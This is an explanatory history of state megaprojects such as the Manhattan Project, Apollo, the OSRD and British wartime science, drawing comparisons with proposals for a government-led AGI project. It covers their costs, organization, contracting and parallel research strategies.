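# State-run megaprojects and the wartime mobilization of science

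## What state megaprojects are, and why AI has revived interest in them

A state megaproject is a very large technical effort that a government starts, pays for and directs toward a stated goal. The best-known examples are American. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Elsewhere, Nazi Germany developed the V-2 ballistic missile, and the Soviet Union and China each built nuclear weapons after the United States had shown it was possible. Most state megaprojects date from the half-century after 1940.

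Artificial intelligence has revived interest in state megaprojects. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Some policymakers and researchers think a government, or a group of governments, should lead that work or take it over. They tend to argue by analogy, saying that AGI needs a "new Manhattan Project" or a new Apollo. The strength of the analogy depends on what the older projects did and which of them the speaker has in mind.

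### Three meanings of "a new Manhattan Project"

People use the phrase for at least three kinds of effort, which differ in how many things they produce and in when they stop.

A crash program aims to deliver one product quickly. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for the US Congress, identifies two features that the atomic bomb and Moon landing programs shared. Each had a single clear goal, so anyone could tell when the work was done. The government was also the customer, so nobody had to sell the result. Such a program can also end once it meets its goal. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost*, in 1973 NASA asked for no further Apollo money, explaining that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished".

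A crash program needs more than money. After the 1973 oil embargo, the US government spent about $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on new energy technology between 1975 and 1980, matching Apollo's average rate. Observers have generally rated the results well below Apollo's. Stine argues that energy research did worse because it had several goals that sometimes conflicted (a diversity of sources, commercial viability, and less pollution) and because its products had to win private buyers. This is plausible, but oil prices also fell sharply by 1986, which would have hurt even a well-run program.

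A mobilization of science works on many problems at once. In the United States, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency, ran most wartime research from 1941. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes this effort as many moonshots pursued together, including radar, rockets, mass-produced penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other programs, for several customers in the American and Allied forces. The atomic bomb began as one of these programs. The OSRD placed roughly 100 contracts for research on atomic fission before the Army took the work over in 1943. Copying only the Manhattan Project would therefore leave out the agency that first established that a bomb was worth pursuing.

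A permanent research system has no end date and no single product. When the war ended, the OSRD's director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, wanted one new agency to fund basic science. Congress debated the idea for five years. In the meantime, Gross and Sampat write, the Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear research, the National Institutes of Health took medicine, and the armed services took weapons. The permanent system also includes the national laboratories, which the government funds and contractors usually run, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research.

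Mixing these up can cause practical problems. In 2020 the US government modeled Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine program, on the Manhattan Project. Officials backed several vaccine candidates at once and paid for factories before anyone knew which candidate would work. The program largely succeeded, but there was no equivalent for diagnostic tests, treatments, contact tracing or school safety. Gross and Sampat argue that the country lacked an OSRD-like body to identify such gaps and contract out the research. They qualify this argument because politics was more fractured in 2020 than in 1941, and private firms and individuals had to put most of the solutions into use.

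### The main cases

The table first lists efforts with one goal or a narrow set of goals, then the OSRD, then the permanent organizations. It also includes Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, as a private comparison. All costs are in then-year dollars, meaning what the sponsor paid, or would have paid, at the prices of the time.

| Case | Dates | Sponsor | Goal | Cost (then-year dollars) | Peak workforce | Outcome |
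|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | US Army | Atomic bomb | $2.2 billion | 125,310 (June 1944) | Three detonations in 1945, two of them over Japanese cities |
| Soviet bomb | 1942–49 | Soviet government | Atomic bomb to match the American one | No reliable total | No peak figure; perhaps 600,000 people in all | First test in August 1949 |
| China's Two Bombs, One Satellite | 1955–70 | Chinese government | Nuclear weapons, missiles, a satellite | Roughly $2.5 billion for the atomic bomb alone, 1957–64 | 300 to 1,000 scientists and engineers on the nuclear side | Atomic bomb 1964, hydrogen bomb 1967, satellite 1970 |
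| German V-2 | 1932–45 | German Army | Ballistic missile | No reliable total | No reliable total; included concentration camp prisoners | About 5,000 people killed by the missile, little effect on the war |
| Apollo | 1960–73 | NASA | Land people on the Moon and return them | $19.4 billion or $25.8 billion, depending on what counts | 433,000 across all of NASA's programs | Six landings, 1969–72 |
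| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | US health and energy agencies, with foreign partners | Read the sequence of human DNA | See below | Spread over laboratories in six countries | Sequence essentially complete in 2003 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | 1987–93 | US Department of Energy | Largest particle accelerator in the world | About $2 billion spent | About 2,000 laboratory staff | Congress canceled it, unfinished |
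| OSRD | 1940–47 (until 1941 as the National Defense Research Committee) | US President, later Congress | Weapons and medicine for the war | $536 million | 1,500 of its own; tens of thousands of scientists at contractors | Radar, the proximity fuze, penicillin; disbanded |
| Naval Reactors | Since 1948 | US Navy and Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear engines for ships | Annual budgets | Small headquarters, large contractors | First nuclear submarine at sea in 1955 |
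| DARPA | Since 1958 | US Department of Defense | Advanced military technology | Annual budgets | Small staff that funds outside researchers | The computer network that preceded the internet, among much else |
| Bell Labs (private comparison) | Since 1925 | AT&T | Technology for the telephone system | Annual budgets | Thousands | Transistor, information theory |

Costs given in the dollars of the year they were spent make old projects look cheap beside newer ones, and converting them to today's prices is an imperfect fix. Stine multiplies the Manhattan Project's cost by ten to get $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Brookings, in its study of what American nuclear weapons cost, multiplies the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945 by more than eleven to get $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so the multiplier for 1996 should be smaller, but it is larger because the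 two studies used different price indexes.

The gap is much wider for Apollo. Stine puts the cost at $97.9 billion in 2008 dollars, and The Planetary Society puts it at $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Part of the difference is general inflation after 2008, and part is that the higher figure includes $5.2 billion (in then-year dollars) for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Most of the rest probably comes from The Planetary Society's use of a NASA index for aerospace prices. The usual figure for the Human Genome Project, about $2.7 billion, is missing from the column because it is in 1991 dollars.

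Cost as a share of the economy is a safer measure. According to Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 percent of American gross domestic product in their most expensive year, which was 1.0 percent of federal spending for the Manhattan Project and 2.2 percent for Apollo.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable in the table. In the essay *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese* (1966), Barnett, a student at the US Army War College, listed the facilities such a program must have had and priced each one at American costs. The other estimates Barnett collected imply totals from $250 million to $6.8 billion, a 27-fold range.

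The workforce figures also need care, because the sources count different people. The Manhattan Project's 125,310 is a headcount for one month. Turnover was high, and *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates from hiring records that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Even that may count some people twice, since it assumes that each hire was a new person. The Soviet figure of 600,000, which Wellerstein repeats from other estimates, is also a cumulative total. Many of those workers had no choice. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* reports that one plutonium site in the Urals had 45,000 builders in 1948, all of them prisoners or soldiers of the interior ministry's construction regiments. The Chinese range comes from the CIA's mid-1960s paper *Cost of the Program* and excludes laborers. Apollo's number is the sum of 390,000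 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA and 10,000 in universities. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives these figures for the agency as a whole.

People who want a new megaproject usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which both reached their goals, but the Super Collider never ran. A project can also meet its technical goal and still be a bad use of a country's resources, or a crime. The V-2 flew and was a technical breakthrough, but the historian Michael Neufeld, interviewed in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), calls it an extraordinarily expensive way to drop a one-ton bomb on a city. He attributes at least 10,000 prisoner deaths to the program, twice the number of people the missile killed.

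### What frontier AI development needs

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how a computer turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training starts with random weights. Developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time, and developers have built them mostly by using more computing power and data, along with better methods.

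Training an AI model takes specialized chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The chips sit in data centers, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A large data center can draw as much power as a city. Training also takes researchers who know how to design a model and keep a long training run from going wrong. The result is a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model, though they still need chips to run it.

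Private companies, rather than governments, run the leading AI projects. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and China has its own. These companies pay for the work with revenue and investors' money, and they hold the model weights. Governments buy their products and regulate them to some degree, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote that training a model could cost $100 billion by 2027, which they put at about 0.4 percent of today's American economy. On those numbers, one model would cost about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did in its most expensive year.

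A state AGI project today would differ from the older cases in two main ways. First, no company was building atomic bombs in 1942, so the Army created an industry from almost nothing, whereas a government that wanted its own AGI project would have to buy, hire, contract with or commandeer an existing industry. Second, stolen model weights are a finished product, while a spy who stole a bomb design still needed the factories and raw material to build it. Medvedev writes that the scientific head of the Soviet project asked for 200 tonnes of pure uranium metal and had 700 grams of uranium powder to begin with.

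AGI also fits Stine's description of a crash program poorly. Chessen and Martell expect it to be a general-purpose technology, which would give it many customers besides the government. There is also no agreed test for having built it. In both respects it looks more like energy research than like a bomb. A government could instead set a narrower goal, such as a model that passes a fixed set of tests, but it might pick the wrong tests.

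### What the cases can be asked

Proposals for a state or international AGI project cite these cases as models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the lines of the Manhattan Project, and Chessen and Martell replied that Apollo, which was public and civilian, was the better pattern. History cannot settle whether AGI is feasible or how it would behave, but it does offer evidence on five questions:

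- Does central control speed the work? The Manhattan Project reached its peak of 125,310 employees in about 22 months, having been little more than a theory on paper. Nobody ran a decentralized American bomb project alongside it, so the comparison has to come from elsewhere.
- Can a government keep the work secret? On August 24, 1949 a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one five days later.
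- Does such a project attract talented people, and what do other fields lose when it does? The CIA's analysts thought China was moving so many of its best scientists out of teaching and into weapons that it might end up with fewer trained researchers than if it had left them there.
- Is it safe? This covers accidents to the people doing the work and harm from the product, and in both cases the pressure of a deadline matters.
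- Who controls the result? The US Army built the bomb, the President decided to use it, and in 1946 a new civilian commission took over the country's atomic work. The scientists who had proposed the project in 1939 held none of those positions.

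## Research by contract: the OSRD and British wartime science

The OSRD chose research problems centrally but left the work to universities and companies. That makes it a useful comparison for the Manhattan Project, where the Army took command of the whole effort. The OSRD was also a new kind of agency, because before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside its own laboratories, except in agriculture.

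### How the OSRD worked

On June 12, 1940, with France about to fall, Vannevar Bush took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal for a National Defense Research Committee. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private research organization, and had the backing of the heads of MIT, Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences. Roosevelt approved, and by the end of the month the committee was set up with Bush as chairman. Its money came from the President's discretionary budget, so it did not have to wait for Congress. A year later Roosevelt made it part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had funds from Congress, a second committee for military medicine, and authority to develop devices as well as research them.

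The committee started with eight members and no other staff. At its first meeting, on July 2, it decided to contract with universities and firms to do research in their own laboratories. According to Carnegie Science (the institution's current name), Bush had favored this from the start. Earlier plans for federal research funding had stalled because scientists wanted autonomy and taxpayers wanted accountability, and the new contracts leaned heavily toward autonomy. Gross and Sampat write that a contractor agreed to investigate a stated problem and report by a stated date, and the government did not dictate the method. Contracts were short, for example six months, with an informal understanding that good progress would bring an extension. Contractors almost always began work after receiving a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

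Ideas for weapons research could come from the OSRD's own scientists, the armed services or an Allied government. A specialist section turned each idea into a proposal with a likely contractor, cost and duration. The committee voted on proposals every week, and Bush made the final decision. The medical committee instead received proposals from laboratories, and outside panels of medical researchers gave each one a letter grade, an early use of peer review. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win this war, so he ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rocketry.

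Bush and his colleagues filled the agency's senior posts largely with people they already knew. In the summer of 1940, they surveyed universities' staff, facilities and current research to find contractors. They preferred those that could start with the least new equipment and hiring, and gave little weight to price or to distributing the money widely. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the work had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists.

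The OSRD paid its contractors' direct costs plus overhead, which covered expenses such as heating, accounting and libraries. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) gives the overhead rates as 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms. A popular account, Hayadan's *America in a test tube 3*, adds that these were percentages of direct labor costs. On that basis, a university that spent $10,000 on wages could claim another $5,000, and a firm another $10,000. The principle was that contractors should neither profit nor lose, though flat rates can only approximate that.

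Patents caused more trouble. The first contracts gave the government sole power to decide who would own an invention, and several companies refused to sign. They would be lending their best people, at cost, for work close to their own business, and the government might then license the results to their competitors. After long negotiations, the committee offered a different clause that gave the contractor the first right to patent and the government a free license for military and national defense uses. The OSRD kept the original clause for medicine and for large university programs such as radar, where the government had paid for the laboratory. It also returned to government ownership of inventions in its fission contracts once a bomb looked possible.

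The OSRD stayed involved after a prototype worked. One of its offices found manufacturers to make enough copies for a field trial, which could mean one radar set or thousands of rockets. Military testers often misused the devices or drew the wrong conclusions, so the OSRD began sending scientists into the field. The scientists helped units use the equipment and discouraged them from relying on it for jobs it could not do. The medical committee also ran trials. Some used prisoners and people in institutions as subjects, which today's rules would not permit.

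Friction was common. The Naval Research Laboratory saw Bush's committee as a competitor, military liaison officers changed jobs too often, and two OSRD divisions fought over radar-guided gunnery. Bush's direct access to Roosevelt helped, though he used it sparingly.

### Where the money went

OSRD spending rose 23-fold in two years, from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, and eventually totaled $536 million. In their history of the agency, Gross and Sampat put the number of contracts at over 2,500, but *America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat 2020) counts 2,254, with 461 contractors. The lower count is probably better because it comes from a complete transcription of the contract records.

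Most of the OSRD's money went to a few places. MIT received 23 percent and Caltech 17 percent. The ten largest university contractors together received 61.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for the ten largest firms. Ten states received 94 percent of the money for weapons research and 89 percent of that for medicine.

MIT, Caltech and Harvard received nearly half of all the funds, and each had a representative on Bush's original committee. Some of this may have been favoritism, but 94 percent of MIT's money paid for a single radar laboratory that drew its staff from around the country, and 95 percent of Caltech's paid for rockets and guided missiles. Critics such as Senator Harley Kilgore objected to the concentration of funds and to the patent terms. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *Crisis Innovation*, regard both questions as unsettled.

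### British radar

Britain had started earlier, on the narrower problem of stopping bombers. In January 1935 a committee of outside scientists began meeting under Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry. Robert Watson Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, found that a proposed death ray would take too much power, but his staff recalled that aircraft reflected radio waves. His colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote a paper proposing lines of radio stations to detect aircraft, a central room to plot the results, and a device to identify friendly planes. A test succeeded that February. Hugh Dowding, who oversaw research for the air force, immediately provided £12,300, and in December the Treasury paid for the first five stations of the network that became Chain Home.

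The equipment was crude. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), German and American prototypes in 1939 were better than almost all the British sets. Britain's advantage was that it had worked out how to use them. From August 1936, officers and civilian scientists at Biggin Hill airfield practiced guiding fighters toward bombers. They had planned to spend a few months on this, but the early procedures for sorting out contradictory reports were inadequate and the trials lasted two years. The resulting system worked as follows:

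1. A coastal radar station detected aircraft and sent its readings to Fighter Command by land line.
2. A "filter room" compared readings from several stations and worked out the raid's position, height, direction and size.
3. Fighter Command passed the track to its regional headquarters and local control stations, in as little as four minutes after the first detection.
4. Controllers sent up fighters and directed them by radio.

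Scientists kept studying the system once it was running. During exercises in 1939 they noticed that controllers often lost track of a raid as it passed from one section to another, so they recommended giving one officer the sole job of following it. By September 1939 Britain had 18 stations operating and had placed radar contracts worth £10 million.

Germany had no filter room. Each air district defended its own targets, and the navy hid its excellent early-warning radar from the air force until 1938. But Germany was planning to attack and had less reason to build a defensive network, so this is weaker evidence for the value of central control than it seems.

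A comparison within Britain is more convincing. The War Office, which ran the army, did not want scientists working closely with officers, and its radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns was poor. When the Battle of Britain began, nobody had worked out how to connect the radar to the guns. The army's low regard for anti-aircraft work probably contributed to these problems, but the army had access to the same science as Fighter Command.

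### Bletchley Park

The British government ran its codebreaking center at Bletchley Park directly rather than by contract, but the center also had to get technical results to commanders in time to use them. The German armed forces encrypted much of their radio traffic with Enigma, a machine whose settings usually changed every day. Operators at listening stations wrote down the signals and sent them to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle. For army and air force messages, a team in Hut 6 worked out the day's settings and decrypted the text. A team in Hut 3 translated it, compared it with earlier messages and decided which commanders needed it. Special units at military headquarters then delivered the intelligence to the few people with clearance.

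The German Enigma machine had far too many possible settings to check by hand. From 1940 Bletchley used bombes, electromechanical machines that tested settings against a guessed fragment of the message. Alan Turing designed them, Gordon Welchman improved them, and an office-machine company built them. In 1944 Bletchley added Colossus, an electronic machine designed by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers, to help break a different cipher used by the German high command.

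Bletchley Park's staff grew from roughly 200 in 1939 to about 9,000 by early 1945, most of them women. The ordinary civil service did not always keep up with its needs. On October 21, 1941, Turing, Welchman and two colleagues went around their superiors and wrote directly to Prime Minister Winston Churchill. They were short of clerks, typists and machine operators, all inexpensive posts, and the shortages were delaying their work. Churchill told his staff to give them what they wanted as an extreme priority.

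### The Tizard Mission

In the fall of 1940 Tizard led a mission to the United States to trade blueprints, data and prototypes for American secrets. The most important item was the cavity magnetron, a small device that generated powerful microwaves. Radar with shorter wavelengths locates targets more precisely and needs smaller antennas, so a microwave set could fit in an aircraft. British, German and American researchers understood this, but earlier devices had been far too weak, and Germany had officially abandoned the research in January 1939.

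Britain needed better airborne radar because its fighters could rarely find bombers in the dark. In January 1941 the air force flew 198 sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. New ground stations and improved airborne sets, still using longer wavelengths, cut the number to 47 within months. The magnetron promised much more, but Britain was short of the people and factories to exploit it.

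### Two programs: radar and penicillin

Soon after seeing the magnetron, Bush's committee set up a single new laboratory for microwave radar at MIT. The university had a few experienced scientists and was near an airport and the sea. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a later radar center at the university, the founders called it the Radiation Laboratory so that outsiders would think it did nuclear physics, which seemed too immature to affect the war. Work began on November 10, 1940, months before the contract was final, and by December a primitive radar set was on a campus roof.

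The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. When someone proposed dividing the work among several universities, the committee refused because it believed a split would reduce efficiency and cause problems with security and coordination. The original plan was to hand working models to manufacturers, but few companies had experience with such equipment. Instead, companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn, and its researchers continued working on their designs in the factories. By 1945 the US military had bought over $3 billion worth of radar.

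Penicillin needed a different arrangement. Scientists at Oxford had purified the drug but could not make enough to test it properly, and in 1941 one of them, Howard Florey, went to the United States for help. Nobody knew which production method would work, so the OSRD supported efforts to grow penicillin from mold in large quantities and to synthesize it chemically at the same time.

To develop penicillin, which is produced by a mold, the OSRD's medical committee persuaded Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to work with a Department of Agriculture laboratory whose staff knew how to grow mold. The committee did not build a laboratory or pay the companies, but it negotiated antitrust waivers and helped the firms get scarce equipment. While supplies were short, it also organized the clinical tests. Hospitals received penicillin free in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered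 more than 10,000 patients. A separate agency, the War Production Board, recruited 20 firms for mass production.

In June 1945 the firms made nearly 650 billion units of penicillin, enough for about 650,000 patients, and the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to under $1. The attempt to synthesize the drug failed during the war. Pursuing parallel approaches normally costs more money but saves time. Here it may have delayed the successful approach, because a cheap synthetic drug would have made the new plants worthless and some firms reportedly hesitated to build them.

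The OSRD had no standard way to organize a program. Radar sets were complicated systems whose parts had to work together, which favored developing them in one laboratory. The skills for making penicillin already existed in several companies, and the OSRD's main contribution was getting those companies to cooperate.

### Effects on later invention

Wartime research also affected where Americans made inventions after the war. Gross and Sampat linked the OSRD's records to US patents granted from 1920 to 1979. They divided the patents into clusters, each consisting of one county and one field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher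 and lower rates. In simplified form, their equation is:

ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes lasting differences between clusters, and the year effect removes nationwide changes from year to year. A separate β for each year measures how strongly the OSRD rate is associated with the change in a cluster's patenting since 1930.

Before the war, patenting in a cluster was not significantly associated with the amount of OSRD research it later received, so the clusters that received more had not been growing faster. Patenting in these clusters rose during the war, fell briefly, and then climbed for decades. Doubling the OSRD rate was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD patents.

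The effect was about as large where postwar government funding was low, which suggests that continued military funding does not explain it. Most of the growth came from firms and other patent holders that had not produced OSRD patents. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work attracted firms and inventors, who then attracted others. The effect came entirely from counties that were already in the top 5 percent for patenting in the 1930s, so it gives little reason to think a government could create a technology center from nothing.

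The OSRD did not choose contractors at random, and it may have picked places that were already about to grow quickly. Similar growth before the war makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The study also cannot separate new invention from invention that moved, and patenting fell after the war in clusters with little OSRD research. There is some evidence of a national gain. In the most heavily funded fields, American patenting grew over 40 percent more than British and French patenting, after allowing for general differences between the countries. The results cannot show whether the form of the contracts mattered or whether any spending on that scale would have had the same effect. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *The roots of US innovation clusters* (2024), Sampat called the OSRD probably the biggest single shock to federal research funding in American history,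 and urged care in generalizing from it.

### The OSRD as a model

Gross and Sampat argue that the OSRD's breadth often makes it a better model than the Manhattan Project, including for climate change. The OSRD could set priorities across a wide range of work and pass information between groups, while contractors chose their own methods.

They also describe serious limits. The OSRD's main customers were armed services that could order people to use its results. Its malaria program tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, but troops took atabrine during the war, a drug already on sale before it. Soldiers disliked the side effects, and General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered them to take it. Private buyers of clean energy technology are not under such orders, and they already own other equipment.

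The OSRD also drew on basic science from before the war and on scientists whose friends and relatives were fighting. Research capacity was scarcer then, so one agency could keep track of most of it. The United States now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 research universities. Much of the evidence about how well the OSRD worked comes from people who helped run it and had reasons to present it favorably.

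Bush did not use the contract model for everything. When the fission program needed industrial plants as well as research, he proposed that the Army build them. This was a first step toward the 1943 handover.

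## The Manhattan Project: one command, parallel methods and industrial contractors

In 1942 nobody knew which kind of factory could make the material for an atomic bomb. The Army put one officer in charge and hired large industrial companies to build and run several kinds at once.

### The technical problem

When a neutron, a small uncharged particle, hits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. A small lump of material loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep the reaction going. The smallest amount that can sustain it is the critical mass. A bomb has to bring a critical mass together very quickly, or the material blows itself apart before much of it has fissioned.

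One of the two materials that looked usable for a bomb was uranium-235, which makes up about 1 in 140 atoms of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two forms, or isotopes, are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 percent, so separating them means exploiting that small difference many times. A single laboratory separator of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999).

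The other material was plutonium, which chemists first identified in early 1941. Inside a nuclear reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two chemically, although they must work by remote control because of the radioactivity. But nobody had yet built a reactor, and the first pure sample of plutonium, isolated in August 1942, was microscopic.

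There were also two main ideas for the bomb itself. In the gun design, ordinary explosive fires one piece of material into another. In the implosion design, explosives surround a ball of material and squeeze it from all sides. Engineers knew almost nothing about implosion, although they knew a great deal about guns.

### Groves's command

The Army started slowly. Colonel James Marshall, who took charge in the summer of 1942, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and the project struggled to get scarce materials. On September 17 the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had run the construction of the Pentagon. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project (2010), Groves acted within two days to obtain the Tennessee site.

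Groves had few people above him. Secretary of War Henry Stimson later explained in *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* that he had given Groves "complete executive charge" and that Groves reported directly to him and the Army's chief of staff. A small committee from the Army, the Navy and the OSRD reviewed the main decisions. Groves kept a small office in Washington and put a deputy, Kenneth Nichols, in command in Tennessee. Nichols called Groves "the biggest S.O.B. I have ever worked for", but said he would choose him again.

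Most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing its purpose. The Department of Energy's history calls secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves ignore the political bargaining that normally surrounds a large public program, as long as the White House supported him.

He also had unusual power over suppliers. In wartime, purchase orders carried priority ratings, and factories had to schedule production accordingly. The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, recorded in its own history that officials kept the project's general rating in line with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating started at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. From September 26, 1942, however, the project could put the emergency rating AAA on any order that needed it. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed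 almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

Groves chose the theoretical physicist Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Oppenheimer supervised all the scientific work, and the Army ran and guarded the site. Groves had wanted to make the scientists Army officers, but some of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected, and it never happened. Groves also accepted a weekly meeting where the laboratory's scientists discussed each other's work, although elsewhere he preferred people to know only what their own jobs required.

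### The contractors

Private companies did most of the building and nearly all of the manufacturing. The table below lists the main contractors alongside a breakdown of spending through the end of 1945 that is reproduced in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013).

| Site | Work | Main contractors | Cost (then-year dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium separation by gaseous diffusion | Kellex (design), J. A. Jones (construction), Union Carbide (operation) | $512 million | 27% |
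| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic uranium separation | Stone & Webster (design and construction), Tennessee Eastman (operation) | $478 million | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Uranium separation by thermal diffusion | H. K. Ferguson | $16 million | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, pilot plutonium plant | DuPont (pilot plant), others | $183 million | 10% |
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium production | DuPont | $390 million | 21% |
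| Los Alamos | Bomb design and assembly | University of California | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, research, overhead, heavy water | Many | $237 million | 13% |

Groves gave the companies deadlines they thought barely possible. In January 1943, while the design of the separation tanks was still changing, he told the Y-12 contractors to have the first group of 96 running by July 1 and to deliver 500 by the end of the year.

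DuPont was the hardest company to recruit. Groves wanted it for plutonium partly because, according to the Nuclear Museum, it had recently developed a continuous manufacturing process for nylon. DuPont's managers pointed out that nobody had shown a chain reaction would work. They thought plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely. Groves appealed to their patriotism and they accepted, on terms meant to protect the company's reputation. Critics had accused DuPont of profiteering in the First World War, so it took its costs plus a fee of one dollar, gave the government all patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. Groves recalled in his memoir, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that the Army paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender and that government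 auditors asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not yet run its full term.

As with OSRD contracts, the contractor would neither profit nor lose, but control of the work was different. DuPont demanded and received full charge of plutonium production. Physicists at the University of Chicago, whose colleague Enrico Fermi had built the first reactor, complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary.

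DuPont's engineers and the physicists were each right about part of the reactor design. In February 1943 DuPont gave up its plan for a helium-cooled reactor and adopted the physicists' water-cooled one. Its engineers then added many extra fuel tubes, which some of the scientists considered excessive caution. In September 1944 the first Hanford reactor lost power a few hours after reaching its initial operating level, and shut itself down the next day. The cause was xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Loading uranium into the extra tubes allowed the operators to raise the power enough to overcome it.

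### Parallel approaches

In May 1942 the OSRD's uranium committee was considering four ways to make bomb material. One was to breed plutonium in reactors. The other three separated uranium isotopes. Gaseous diffusion pushed a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. The centrifuge method spun the gas, and the electromagnetic method used a magnet to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The committee could not decide which of the four was best, so it recommended all of them.

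James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's closest colleagues, had argued that discarding methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes this as the basic case for developing several solutions at once. By November the centrifuge looked hopeless because vibration kept breaking the test machines, so the project dropped it and kept the other three methods.

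Some simple probability shows why this is attractive. Suppose there are *n* methods, each with the same chance *p* of working, and that the success of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If three methods each have an independent 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. With one method it is 50 percent, with two 75 percent and with four about 94 percent. Each extra method adds half as much as the one before. Work in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, found a roughly similar pattern, with the benefit falling quickly after three or four methods.

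The weak point is the assumption that the methods fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance of a problem that would defeat all three. If each method still has a 50 percent chance overall, it must have a 62.5 percent chance when the shared problem is absent. The chance that at least one works is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.375³), or about 76 percent, and adding more methods could not raise it above 80 percent.

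The Manhattan Project's production plants shared several problems. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated, which made every plant look too small. The plants also competed for skilled workers, and the material they made would be useless without a bomb design that suited it.

### Building before the research was finished

Pursuing several methods at once protected the project against choosing the wrong one, but it did not make any of them faster. To save time, Groves relied on concurrency, building the plants while scientists were still doing the research that should have determined their design.

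In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, Groves said he had been led to believe that the work was almost ready for blueprints. On October 5, 1942, he asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb, expecting an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent. They told him it was correct to within a factor of ten, so an estimate of 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 pounds to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who had to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests, but he decided to build anyway.

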